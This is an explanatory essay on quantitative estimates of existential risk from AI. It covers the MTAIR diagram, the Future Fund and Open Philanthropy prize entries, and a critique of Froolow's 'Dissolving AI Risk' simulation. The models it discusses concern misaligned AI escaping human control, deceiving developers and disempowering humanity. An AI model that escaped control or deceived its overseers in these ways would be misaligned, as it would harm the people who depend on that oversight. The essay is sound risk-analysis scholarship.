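Multiplying the two averages gives 20%, but the correct answer is 24%. A premise chain can also give 24% if its author estimates the second probability on the assumption that the first premise is true. If the leading project is misaligned, the takeoff was probably fast, so the project has a 48% chance of gaining the advantage, and 50% × 48% is 24%. The graph makes this adjustment automatically, whereas the author of a chain has to make it by judgement.

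A graph also adds probabilities when something can happen in more than one way. In the MTAIR diagram, a leading project counts as misaligned if its AI is misaligned, or if its AI is aligned but the people in charge are dangerous. If the chance of the first is 30%, and the people are dangerous in 10% of the remaining cases, the total is 30% + 70% × 10% = 37%. The two final outputs can't both happen in the model, so their probabilities add as well.

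The MTAIR diagram includes some of the catastrophes that Carlsmith's product leaves out. It also includes human misuse and destructive competition, and it doesn't stop at 2070, so if the diagram produced a total above his 5%, that would not show that his estimate was too low.

The extra detail requires more probabilities. Carlsmith's chain needs six, while a single node with five yes-or-no inputs can need 32, one for each combination of answers. Gates and naive Bayes classifiers reduce that number by adding assumptions about how the inputs combine.

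### How far the numbers got

When the series began in July 2021, the team said the quantitative half of the project was still mostly being planned.

| Part | State in the 2021 posts |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general beliefs | The team had built the classifier in Analytica |
| Paths to HLMI | Formulas and a few worked examples, with several distributions still planned |
| Takeoff | Planned a distribution for economic growth; had not settled how to define or count the remaining breakthroughs |
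| Learned optimisation | A detailed structure, without published values |
| Safety agendas | Partial sketches of three research programmes, with others missing |
| Failure modes | Mostly yes-or-no logic, with wide uncertainty about how large a lead is decisive |

A team member told a reader that users of the software could already enter their own numbers and see updated results in a dashboard the team had built. But the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or formally collected estimates from experts. It shared the model privately. Its final post was about how it might gather expert judgements, starting with finding out whether experts meant the same things by the same terms.

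The 2022 summary report describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can accept probability estimates. There seems to be no later release of the full diagram with the numbers filled in. In 2023, members of the team published results from a much smaller model of Carlsmith's six premises. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to turn written arguments into diagrams of this kind.

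## What did the 2022 worldview prize ask for, and which entries answered with a model?

In September 2022 the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. It published three probabilities and invited people to argue that they should be higher or lower. The fund collapsed before it could pay, and a smaller contest replaced the prize in 2023.

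Most entrants to the two contests wrote essays. The few numerical models included a network of linked probabilities, an estimate that multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, and a set of historical base rates. Of these three, only the network carried probability distributions through a model of AI catastrophe. Simulations by an entrant writing as Froolow also did this.

### The published probabilities

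*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) lists the three figures and the changes the Future Fund would pay for.

| Question | Published figure | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
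| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The announcement describes a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. By its definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived once AI transforms the world as deeply as those programs would, even if people still do a few of the jobs.

The three figures were the personal estimates of Nick Beckstead, who led the fund. He defined them as fair betting odds. At 15%, he would be about as willing to risk $15 to win $85 on the catastrophe happening as to risk $85 to win $15 on it not happening. Each question therefore needed one number, and the announcement gave no rule for reducing a distribution to a single number.

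Beckstead thought Carlsmith's premise probabilities were "pretty reasonable" but found the total perhaps somewhat low. The prize question assumes that AGI arrives, so the closest comparison leaves out Carlsmith's timelines link. His other five figures multiply to 7.9%, about half of Beckstead's 15% and just above the 7% threshold. Lowering the disempowerment link from 40% to 35% would bring the product below 7%.

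Beckstead also believed that the chance of AGI per year was about twice as high at the start of the period as at the end of the century, and fell roughly linearly in between. This decline fits both of his published dates and implies about a 42% chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying 42% by 15% gives an overall risk of about 6%, close to Carlsmith's original 5%.

### What the thresholds rewarded

The lower thresholds were easier to reach. Going from 15% to 3% means dividing the odds, p/(1 − p), by about 6, while going from 15% to 75% means multiplying them by 17. A long chain of premises can also produce a very low probability even when each step looks likely. Ten steps at 70% each multiply to 2.8%, low enough for the largest prize.

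Some entries addressed these targets directly. EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists a post titled "The probability that Artificial General Intelligence will be developed by 2043 is extremely low", and Froolow's first entry reported how much of its distribution lay below 3%. Their authors may have held these views regardless of the prize, and other entries argued for more concern. On LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page, the two entries with the most votes are Katja Grace's counterarguments to the case for AI risk and a post by the user porby on why strong general AI is coming soon.

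The thresholds offered little to someone who thought 15% was a reasonable average but wanted to show how uncertain it was. In the comments on the announcement, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that academic reviewers had raised this kind of objection to an earlier report on AI timelines by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. One reviewer, Joseph Halpern, was uncomfortable with using a single probability measure at all. Davidson replied that such objections were about precision and didn't show whether his estimate was too high or too low.

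An entry could still win a prize without crossing a threshold. The fund promised $50,000 each to the three analyses that most informed its views, at least three further prizes of $15,000, and $200,000 for a new standard reference or standard critique. The fund kept the final decision, but a panel of superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment would review some entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000.

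Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented that he had started writing a case for high risk but didn't know which of Beckstead's doubts to address. Beckstead came close to asking for models in his reply. He said it would help to explain how Carlsmith's probabilities should change, or to offer a different set of propositions "with probabilities attached and mapped to a conclusion".

### The collapse and the 2023 contest

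FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes would very probably never be paid, and encouraged entrants to save their work for a contest at Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy (2023) launched that contest in March and closed it on 31 May. It offered six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totalling $225,000. The contest kept the questions about AGI by 2043 and about catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, but dropped the thresholds. Entrants could now win by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution, even if the judge's central estimate stayed the same.

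The judges, all Open Philanthropy employees, disagreed widely before they read the entries. Their probabilities of catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%, which included the Future Fund's 7% and 35% thresholds. Their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions. The first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not expecting advanced AI within 30 years, and to Quintin Pope, who disputed an argument from human evolution that AI would suddenly escape its training. The second prizes went to David Wheaton, for arguing that deceptive AI is unlikely by default, and to Zach Freitas-Groff, for his base rates. The third prizes went to Michael Cohen, for arguing that AI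 trained by imitation is probably safe, and to Froolow's first entry, under the author's real name, Alex Bates.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 forecasting tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its views. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%.

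Most of the winners were sceptical, but Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument and that another panel might reasonably have chosen differently. He later told a reader that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views much. He was not surprised that the winners were less worried than the judges, because the contest was meant to attract challenges to the judges' views.

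### Pilditch's network

The model closest to the MTAIR diagram came from T. D. Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex reasoning who disclaimed expertise in AI. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (Pilditch, 2022) is an amended version of an entry posted for the original prize on 1 November 2022. The figures below come from the original entry.

The model is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each proposition has a probability for every combination of answers to the propositions that feed into it. Five inputs have no propositions feeding into them.

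| Input | Central value for 2070 |
|---|---|
| Building AGI is feasible and affordable | 65% |
| A workable design exists | 65% |
| Developers can't recognise the AGI's dangerous features | 50% |
| Developers don't understand the system they put it into well enough to spot misuse | 40% |
| That system would let an AGI cause an existential catastrophe | 20% |

Each input has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and most of the conditional probabilities have smaller ones. For each date, the simulation draws a full set of these values 10,000 times and runs the network with each set.

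The network's main conditions come from criminal law. Somebody must have built an AGI, and it must have means (enough power), motive (misaligned goals) and opportunity (the ability to escape human control). If all four conditions hold and people have an incentive to deploy the AGI, the chance of catastrophe is 95%. Without that incentive, the chance is 10%, to allow for accidents, deception and malicious users.

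Carlsmith used a single figure of 80% for incentives. Pilditch also uses 80% when developers can't see the danger, but only 1% when they can see that the AGI is misaligned and able to escape control. The two cases are equally likely in 2070, so the average incentive to deploy such an AGI is about 40%.

The central values for 2070 can be combined by hand:

1. The chance that AGI is feasible and has a workable design is 65% × 65%, or 42%.
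2. The chance that the surrounding system is vulnerable is 20%.
3. Misalignment and escape from control each have an 80% chance if developers don't understand that system and a 60% chance if they do. The chance of both is 40% × 0.8² + 60% × 0.6², or 47%.
4. Given all this, the chance that people build the AGI and it causes a catastrophe is about 40%, almost all of it from cases in which people have an incentive to deploy it.

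These multiply to about 1.6%. The full simulation gives a mean of 1.68% with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. Using distributions barely changed the average, as expected when the draws are independent. The small difference probably comes from draws that would have fallen below 0% or above 100%.

If AGI arrives by 2070, the risk rises to 5.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The network also puts the chance of AGI by 2043 at 5.6%. Both means were low enough for a $500,000 prize, but one standard deviation above 5.3% is 8.7%, which exceeds the 7% threshold. Pilditch told the judges that they could use the upper figure, and that the answer should include the uncertainty either way.

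Pilditch argued that ignoring shared causes can lead to large errors, but one of the shared causes in this network has little effect. Developers' ignorance of the surrounding system raises the chance of both misalignment and escape. Given a workable design, treating misalignment and escape as independent would lower the 47% in step 3 only to 46%.

The 20% for a vulnerable system matters much more. The final risk estimate is proportional to it, so a value of 40% would double the estimate. Pilditch called this a priority for further research and described many of the conditional probabilities as placeholders. The amended version adds that several inputs had probably risen since the original because GPT models had developed rapidly.

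### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered the 2023 contest with *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). The paper covers only timelines and gives no probability of takeover. By transformative AGI they mean roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they consider a much higher bar than expensive superhuman AI or cheap AI with uneven abilities.

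| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
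| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined distributions to get the 16% for cost, but only that single figure enters the product. The other nine probabilities are also single values, so the result doesn't show how uncertain they were about the overall probability.

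They argued that a chain of conditional probabilities shows the many ways in which progress could be large but incomplete. Ten steps would have to average about 79% for their product to reach even 10%. That argument works only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, if chip production has already grown massively by 2043, a war that destroyed the main chip factories probably hasn't happened, so the chance of avoiding derailment by war should be higher than it looks today.

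Readers made similar objections when the paper came out. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that AGI would probably exist for some time before it became transformative, so something could go wrong in between. The dispute has a limited effect on the estimate, because the last five links together lower it only from 1.1% to 0.4%. A much higher estimate would require higher probabilities for the first five links, especially the 16% for cost.

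### Base rates without a chain

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and counted how often they ended badly. The entry collects single estimates within each group of comparable events (a reference class) and summarises them with weighted averages, without using a premise chain or a simulation.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
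|---|---|---|
| Share of species that die out because a much more intelligent species appears | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Chance of human extinction from known threats, such as asteroids | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Chance of human extinction from a threatening invention | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Share of products with a serious defect | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the figure for inventions depends heavily on the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff used a standard one, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which gives an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions without an extinction. The estimate is 4.5% after ten such inventions and 0.5% after a hundred. It therefore depends on how many past inventions count as threatening, which he admits is subjective.

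Across the reference classes, his estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. His estimates for "takeover" range from 5% to 60%, with averages between about 16% and 26%. The takeover figure is the expected share of humanity's resources that AI would control, so 20% could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of them or that it has a one in five chance of controlling them all. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between the extinction and takeover figures, because the extinction figure leaves out permanent disempowerment and the takeover figure includes AI control that might turn out well for people.

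Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and at least one of the averages is wrong. The summary gives a weighted mean of 30.5% for the share of the economy that AI could automate, which is below the lowest value in the group, 34.3%. Correcting this error could change the takeover averages, but the much wider range for extinction comes mainly from the choice of comparison. Comparing AI with the arrival of humans among other animals gives a far higher estimate than comparing it with asteroids.

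## How did "Dissolving AI Risk" turn 18.7% into 1.6%?

Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) applied Sandberg and colleagues' treatment of the Fermi paradox to a version of Carlsmith's chain. Froolow asked 42 people for the probability of each of the six links. Multiplying the average answers for each link gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Froolow then picked one answer per link at random, multiplied the six answers, repeated this 5,000 times, and averaged the products to get 1.6%.

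Both figures come from the same answers and use the same kind of average, the geometric mean of odds. Most of the difference comes from whether the averaging happens before or after the multiplication. With ordinary averages, the two procedures give almost the same result, a little under 10%.

### The survey

Froolow first searched the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong for models that set out the steps to an AI catastrophe and gave each step a probability. The eleven results were Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it that gave the same steps different probabilities. Those probabilities didn't fit the Future Fund's question, which assumes that AGI arrives and asks only about loss of control, so Froolow ran a new survey.

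The respondents came from LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen of the 42 described themselves as experts, some only marginally. Froolow had meant to include the AI Alignment Forum, a site for more technical research, but left it out by mistake.

The survey also had six links, but they differed somewhat from Carlsmith's. It told respondents to assume that AGI had been invented, which removed the timelines link, and it set no deadline for the catastrophe. It added a link requiring that nobody orders the AGI to do something catastrophic, to separate loss of control from deliberate misuse. It also seems to have weakened the high-impact failure link. Carlsmith's version requires misaligned systems to cause more than $1 trillion of damage, while the survey asked whether AGI would encounter inputs that gave it the power to do a lot of damage.

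| Link, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
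| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six averages** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| Overall risk, when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Froolow attributed almost all of the gap between the experts and the full group to the disempowerment link. That link is the largest single cause, but using the experts' figure for it alone would raise the full group's product only from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over half the way to the experts' 29.6%.

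The main analysis uses all 42 people, a choice Froolow had committed to before seeing the results. Froolow saw no objective way to decide who counted as an expert, and noted that the full group's figures were closer to the Future Fund's 15%.

Froolow had no training in survey design and listed several faults in the survey. Some respondents assumed that no other disaster would destroy humanity first, while others didn't, which probably made the answers slightly too high on average. People also understood "alignment" in different ways. The form accepted only one number per link, although some respondents said their real view had two peaks. Ten people expected AGI in 2070 or later, while the Future Fund's question assumes it arrives by then. Froolow kept their answers because they didn't differ significantly from the rest, though with only ten people the comparison could have missed a moderate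 difference.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

Each average in the table is a geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean for n answers is the nth root of the product of their odds.

This calculation fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%. The odds for 0% are zero, so a single such answer makes the average zero, while the odds for 100% are infinite. Froolow therefore changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, reasoning that these people must have meant "almost certain".

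No other answers changed, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% ended up more certain than one who wrote 100%. Froolow considered this inelegant but harmless. However, the choice of 1% somewhat affects the 1.6% result. If Froolow had replaced zeros with 0.1%, each zero would have lowered the final geometric mean by about a twentieth, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed.

### How the simulation works

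"Dissolving AI Risk" uses the method that Sandberg and colleagues applied to published estimates for the Drake equation, but with survey answers in place of those estimates. For each of the six links, the simulation independently picks a respondent at random and takes that person's answer. It then multiplies the six answers to get one synthetic point estimate, and repeats the process to produce 5,000 of them.

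Suppose the six picks are 98%, 80%, 60%, 90%, 10% and 95%, which are invented numbers. The running product goes from 98% to 78.4%, 47.0%, 42.3%, 4.2% and 4.0%. The fifth pick, for disempowerment, lowers the product the most. If it had been 60% instead of 10%, the result would have been 24.1%. If the second and fifth picks had both been 10%, the result would have been 0.5%.

The arithmetic mean of these three results (24.1%, 4.0% and 0.5%) is about 9.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds is about 3.9%.

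The six answers in a synthetic estimate can come from six different people, so most of the estimates represent a set of views that no respondent holds. With 42 answers for each link, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations.

Froolow uses the answers about disempowerment, most commonly 60%, to show why high and low draws don't cancel out. Six draws of 60% multiply to about 5%. Replacing one with 10% and another with 100% lowers the product to 1.3%, because even a draw of 100% can't raise the product of the other five.

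Froolow acknowledges that the answers vary much less than the estimates for the Drake equation, in which one factor spans hundreds of powers of ten. Most of the effect has to come from answers below about 10%, which were uncommon. By Froolow's count, ten respondents gave 19 such answers, out of about 250 in the whole survey. But the simulation spreads these 19 across many synthetic estimates. If every link had 42 answers, at least 37% of the synthetic estimates would contain one or more of them.

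### The results

The geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, and the arithmetic mean was 9.65%. The 1.6% is an approximation, because calculating it directly meant multiplying 5,000 small numbers, and the product was too small for Froolow's spreadsheet to store. A reader pointed out that averaging the logarithms avoids the problem.

Froolow put more weight on the shape of the distribution than on the 1.6%, and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. According to the essay's text, about 38% of the synthetic estimates fell in the lowest band, and about another 13% fell between that band and 3%. The total, about 51%, only just supports the claim.

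However, the 38% is doubtful, because a reader who summarised the results put 33.2% of the estimates below 1%. With 5,000 draws, chance would usually move a share of this size by less than one percentage point, so the two figures can't both describe the same band in the same run. If 33.2% is right and the 13% is unchanged, only 46% of the estimates were below 3%. These numbers support saying only that about half of the estimates were below 3%, which puts the median at around 3%.

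At the high end, readers of the essay quoted a figure of 7.6% for the share of estimates above 35%, and Froolow reported that about 5% were at 50% or higher. These high estimates keep the arithmetic mean far above the median. If 51% of the estimates are below 3%, they contribute at most about 1.5 percentage points to the mean of 9.65%, so the other 49% must average between 17% and 20%. Froolow acknowledged that a pessimist could conclude from the same distribution that anyone who learned we were not in a low-risk world would have to think the risk was much higher than they had thought before.

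The "worlds" in these statements are combinations of survey answers. The 51% is the share of combinations whose answers multiply to less than 3%. It is the chance that we live in a low-risk world only if random mixtures of 42 people's opinions are a good guide to what the risk might be.

Froolow didn't consider 1.6% negligible. If a doctor said that donating bone marrow to a stranger carried a 1.6% chance of death, Froolow would have to think very hard before agreeing.

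### Why the two figures differ

Froolow described the change from 18.7% to 1.6% as the result of taking uncertainty into account. But that depends on the average. In reply to a reader, Froolow also worked out the product of the links' arithmetic means, which completes this comparison:

| Type of average | Average each link, then multiply | Multiply each synthetic estimate, then average |
|---|---|---|
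| Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.74% | 9.65% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes, as expected when the simulation draws each link independently. Froolow attributed the small difference to missing answers, but random sampling could also produce it. Because the simulation did not lower the mean risk, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), by members of the MTAIR project, calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion.

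The geometric mean of odds changes so much because it gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%. Take three answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%. Their arithmetic mean is 83%, but the geometric mean of their odds is 99%. Froolow chose this average for the survey because it treats 99.99% as a much stronger opinion than 99%. Answers near 0% pull the average down in the same way. For 50%, 1% and 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is 17% and the geometric mean of odds is 1%.

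All six links have averages above 50%, and on balance using the geometric mean of odds pushes them up. Their product is 9.74% with arithmetic means and 18.7% with geometric means of odds. The synthetic estimates are mostly small, so when Froolow averages those, the same method pushes the result down, to 1.6%. Because 18.7% is above the arithmetic figure and 1.6% is below it, comparing them with each other makes the effect of uncertainty look larger than comparing either with the arithmetic figure.

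Most of the fall happens even without mixing different people's answers. When Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers and then took the geometric mean of the odds, the result was about 2.3%. When asked directly for the overall probability, respondents gave an average of 23.2%, about ten times what their own six answers implied. This weakens one of the essay's claims about data quality. Froolow took the closeness of 23.2% and 18.7% as a sign that people's overall estimates agreed with their answers to the separate links, but the fair comparison is between 23.2% and 2.3%, because both average one total per person.

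This could mean that people are bad at multiplying in their heads, as Froolow argues. It could also mean that some respondents estimated individual links carelessly, or believed in routes to catastrophe that the six links leave out. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of average also affected the prize, since 1.6% was low enough for the Future Fund's largest award, but 9.65% was too high even for the smaller one, which required an estimate below 7%. Froolow only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, and a 2023 follow-up essay by Froolow used the arithmetic mean for each link instead. With the same survey, this put the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe at about 9.7%.

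### Froolow's checks

Froolow ran the simulation again with different data and with a shorter chain.

| Check | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | Used only the 14 self-described experts | 35% to 40% of estimates below 3%; a higher geometric mean of odds than in the main analysis |
| Rescaled reviewers | Used the figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, with the odds multiplied by 1.5 and the timelines link set to 100% | 35% to 40% of estimates below 3%; a geometric mean of odds between those of the main and expert analyses |
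| Unadjusted reviewers | Used the same figures as they stood, including timelines | Low-risk estimates much more common than high-risk ones |
| Tiny changes | Moved each of Carlsmith's figures by no more than 1%, 20 times | Almost the same as Carlsmith's original 5% |
| Four links | Merged two pairs of links | Fewer very low estimates; about the same geometric mean of odds |

The first two checks, which are the most informative, contradict the essay's main claim. In both, only 35% to 40% of the estimates were below 3%, so a risk above 3% was more likely than one below it. Froolow concluded that the checks supported the main argument, because the distributions were still lopsided and the best estimate was still "somewhere around or below" 3%. The distributions are lopsided across the datasets, but the claim that we probably live in a world with less than 3% risk barely holds in the full survey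 and fails in the other datasets.

In the second check, Froolow rescaled the estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers to fit the Future Fund's question. The rescaling multiplies the odds by 1.5, which turns 40% into 50% and 80% into about 86%. Applying it to Carlsmith's own figures, with timelines at 100%, gives a total of 15.2%, almost exactly the Future Fund's 15%. Froolow admitted that the adjustment had no theoretical justification. Because Froolow chose the factor to match a known answer, the check can't independently support the average level of risk, but it does show how results would be spread around that level given a different group's range of estimates.

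The unadjusted figures measure yet another quantity, the risk of catastrophe by 2070 without assuming that AGI arrives, so a low total can come from doubts about timelines alone. This check shows that the lopsided shape doesn't depend on Froolow's survey, but it gives little information about the size of the risk once AGI exists.

The check with tiny changes tests whether the spreadsheet calculates correctly. If the method produced low estimates even when the inputs were nearly certain, something would be wrong with the calculation. Moving all six of Carlsmith's figures by a full percentage point in the same direction would keep the product between 4.6% and 5.7%, so the check was right to produce a narrow range.

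In the last check, Froolow addresses the worry that anyone could make the risk look small by adding uncertain steps. Froolow combines disempowerment and catastrophe into one step, because the first might be nearly inseparable from the second, and combines deployment with access to high-impact inputs, in case any real use of AGI would give it that access. Very low estimates became rarer because the computer could no longer draw six low answers from six different people.

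The geometric mean of odds hardly changed when links were merged, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Froolow appears to have formed each merged link by multiplying the respondent's own two answers, which kept every condition in the model. The average logarithm of a product is the sum of the average logarithms of its factors, however the answers are paired, so merging links this way doesn't change the geometric mean of the probabilities. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when they are small, so the geometric mean of odds had to stay about the same too. A stronger test would have removed a condition or asked people for a new estimate of the combined step.

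### Dropping the extreme answers

The most damaging check came from a reader, who asked how much the result depended on the most extreme 10% of answers for each link. The reader noted that Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had discarded its highest and lowest forecasts for each step when estimating nuclear risk. The reader argued that there was more reason to discard extreme answers in this survey, because some respondents might not have thought much about AI risk, might have disliked the six-link format or might have rushed.

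The reader also suspected that the simulation magnified the influence of such people. Suppose one of the 42 people gives extremely low answers for three links. That person supplies one of the 42 totals in a plain average of people's totals, or 2.4%, but about 7% of the simulation's synthetic estimates contain at least one of the three answers.

Froolow reran the simulation without the top and bottom 10% of answers for each link, or about four answers at each end. The headline figure, the geometric mean of odds, rose from 1.6% to about 7%. This moved it from well inside the range for the Future Fund's largest prize to the edge of the range for the smaller one. The distribution still leaned towards low risk, but far fewer estimates were extremely low.

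Froolow accepted that this was an important limitation and admitted overlooking it. After the trimming, only the disempowerment link still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more, so most of the uncertainty the method depends on was gone. Froolow didn't feel qualified to say whether removing it was reasonable.

In a later reply, Froolow argued for keeping the low answers. Even after a clinical trial, the plausible results for a cancer drug can range from much better than existing treatments to no better, or even worse. It would be surprising if people knew nearly every link in an AI catastrophe more precisely than doctors know the effect of a drug they have tested. This comparison supports wide uncertainty about the links, but it doesn't show that the survey's lowest answers measure that uncertainty well, and the 1.6% depends on exactly how low those answers are.

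### Weaknesses that Froolow acknowledged

Froolow had found only one chain to work with, so the essay says little about structural uncertainty. For example, it deals with a single AGI. Froolow thought that respondents were probably imagining whichever AGI would come closest to causing a catastrophe, but if they were imagining the first one, the chain could understate the danger. The survey's average for disempowerment implies that people have a 43% chance of containing a dangerous system. If they had to contain two, and the attempts were independent, they would have only an 18% chance of containing both. Froolow addressed structural uncertainty in the 2023 follow-up.

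Froolow also called the method "incredibly brittle" when the links are correlated. If the first AGI were a simulated human brain, for instance, alignment might be easy because the system would already have human values. Sampling the links separately ignores connections like this. Froolow tried a correction but decided it needed a better statistician.

Finally, the result depends on how accurately the respondents judged the risk. Froolow described the 1.6% as what "AI-interested rationalists" believe after a correction for lopsided uncertainty, and expected the MTAIR project to replace the survey with better numbers. Yet when asked directly for the overall risk, almost all of the respondents gave a figure above 1.6%. A reader pointed to a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of people working on long-term AI risk, in which the lowest of 44 answers was 1.9% and the averages ranged from 20% to 40%.

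Froolow replied that the Fermi paradox had looked the same before 2018, when nearly everyone expected many alien civilisations because they had overlooked the same statistical point. But the earlier authors had estimated a number of civilisations, while Froolow's respondents had already been asked for the probability of catastrophe.

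## What did the MTAIR team find when it rebuilt the six-premise chain?

Froolow had hoped that the MTAIR project would replace the survey with better numbers. In August 2023, members of the project published an interactive model of Carlsmith's six premises, but it used existing estimates from the people who had reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. As Froolow had found, the median probability of catastrophe fell a long way as uncertainty about the premises grew, while the mean hardly changed.

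Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander describe the model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They built it in Analytica, a program made by Lumina. Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?* lists Chrisman as Lumina's chief technology officer, so the praise for Analytica in *A Model-based Approach* comes partly from its maker. The arithmetic would be the same in any program.

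The team hoped that a shared model would help people who disagree about AI risk find out why. Its example was a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After the parties started using a shared model, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. But those organisations could presumably check many of their model's inputs, while nobody can yet check the probability that a misaligned AI would disempower humanity.

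### What the model contains

The model has about 150 objects, arranged as an influence diagram, and runs in a web browser. The first page has six sliders, one for each premise. Users choose a time frame, such as "by 2070", and set the sliders to their own probabilities. The model then multiplies them. The settings in the article's first example give a 0.37% chance of catastrophe. The team notes that many AI safety specialists would consider this extremely optimistic.

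The article lists seven conditions rather than Carlsmith's six, because it splits high-impact failure in two: people deploy misaligned APS systems, and those systems are *capable* of causing a large global catastrophe. Carlsmith's premise requires the damage to happen. A system might be capable of great damage without doing any, so someone who answered the article's version could reasonably give a higher probability.

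A menu lets users replace their own answers with Carlsmith's, those of one or more reviewers, or the median of all the reviewers' answers. Some reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem.

With all the reviewers selected, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives "the median among the reviewers" as 9.15%. This appears to be the product of the median answers for the six links, because multiplying the medians of the reviewers' published answers gives about 9%. The median of the twelve reviewers' own totals is only about 3%. The superforecasters' answers showed the opposite pattern, since their median total was well above the product of their median links.

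### From a list of answers to a curve

The MTAIR model fits a smooth curve to people's answers and draws from that curve, whereas Froolow's simulation drew from the answers themselves. The curve is a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), follows a bell curve. Every value of the log-odds corresponds to a probability between 0% and 100%, so the model can't draw a probability outside that range.

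The fit for the incentives link, for example, uses figures from eleven reviewers: one answered 20%, three 50%, one 65%, four 80% and two 90%.

1. Convert each answer to log-odds. An answer of 20% becomes −1.39, 50% becomes 0, 65% becomes 0.62, 80% becomes 1.39 and 90% becomes 2.20.
2. Measure their spread. The standard deviation of the eleven values is about 1.1.
3. Centre the bell curve on the median answer. The median is 80%, so the centre is 1.39.
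4. Draw a value x from this bell curve and convert it back to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A draw one standard deviation below the centre gives 57%, and one standard deviation above it gives 92%. The low draw is 23 percentage points from the median and the high draw only 12, so the curve's mean, just over 75%, is lower than its median.

The curve only roughly matches the reviewers' answers. Four of the eleven reviewers (36%) answered 50% or less, but only about 10% of the curve is in that range. About 23% of the curve is above 90%, although no reviewer answered above 90%. The average answer is 67%, eight points below the curve's mean. The match is poor because the answers are lopsided, and the curve's centre is based on their median while its width is based on all of them.

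The width can also depend heavily on one person's answer. Of the ten reviewers who gave a figure for alignment difficulty, nine answered between 15% and 80%, and Thorstad answered 0.1%. Removing Thorstad's answer reduces the standard deviation of the log-odds from about 2.5 to 1.1, and the middle 90% of the fitted curve narrows from a range of about 2% to 99% to one of about 25% to 91%. A reader had found the same weakness in Froolow's survey.

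### The outputs

The results depend on what the user selects.

| Central values | Spread around them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The article's first example | None | 0.37% |
| Reviewers' medians | None | 9.15% |
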